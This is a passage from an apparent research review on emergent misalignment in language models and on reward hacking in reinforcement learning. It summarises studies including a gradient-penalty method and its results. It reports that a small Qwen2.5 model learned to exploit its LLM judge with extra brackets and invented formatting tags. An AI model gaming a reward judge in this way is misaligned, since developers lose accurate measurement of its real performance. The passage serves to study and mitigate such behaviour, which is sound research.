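Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that models misaligned by different datasets share nearly the same internal direction of misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues later confirmed this in one model for medical and financial advice, whose directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. But the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. There may therefore be several broad solutions, and a finding about the stability of one may not apply to the others.

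*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread less between subjects when the original model had learned the task less well. This may be because well-learned tasks rely on computations that several subjects share. If so, whether the broad solution is easier to reach could depend on what the model already knew.

Measuring breadth is difficult too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the test prompts substantially changes the measured rate. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained the effect. These problems directly affect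 geometric comparisons, which require each solution to be classified reliably first.

### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward usually comes from an imperfect substitute for what developers want, such as another model acting as judge. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

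Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacking often corresponds to sharp maxima of the reward. A judge might accept a wrong answer only if it has a particular format, for instance, so a small change would lose the reward. They trained models to maximise

reward − γ · (size of the reward's gradient)²,

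where γ sets the strength of the penalty. A small gradient means that the reward changes slowly as the weights move.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a small language model as judge. These are the true accuracies on test problems:

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% |
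| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Its gradient grew as the hacking began.

Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness itself in a separate experiment on summarising Reddit posts. They perturbed the weights in 32 random ways and recorded the largest fall in reward. After each initial spike, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's errors declined together.

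In these results the unwanted behaviour goes with sharpness, the opposite of the pattern in emergent misalignment. But Ackermann and colleagues did not compare a hacking solution with an intended one at equal reward, and the gradient penalty may help by changing what the model learns during training. Their theory also assumes that the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, which may fail in maths, where one wrong digit can make a solution wrong. They warn that if a judge consistently rewards a wrong kind of answer, the hacking solution could be flat, and their method might then encourage it.
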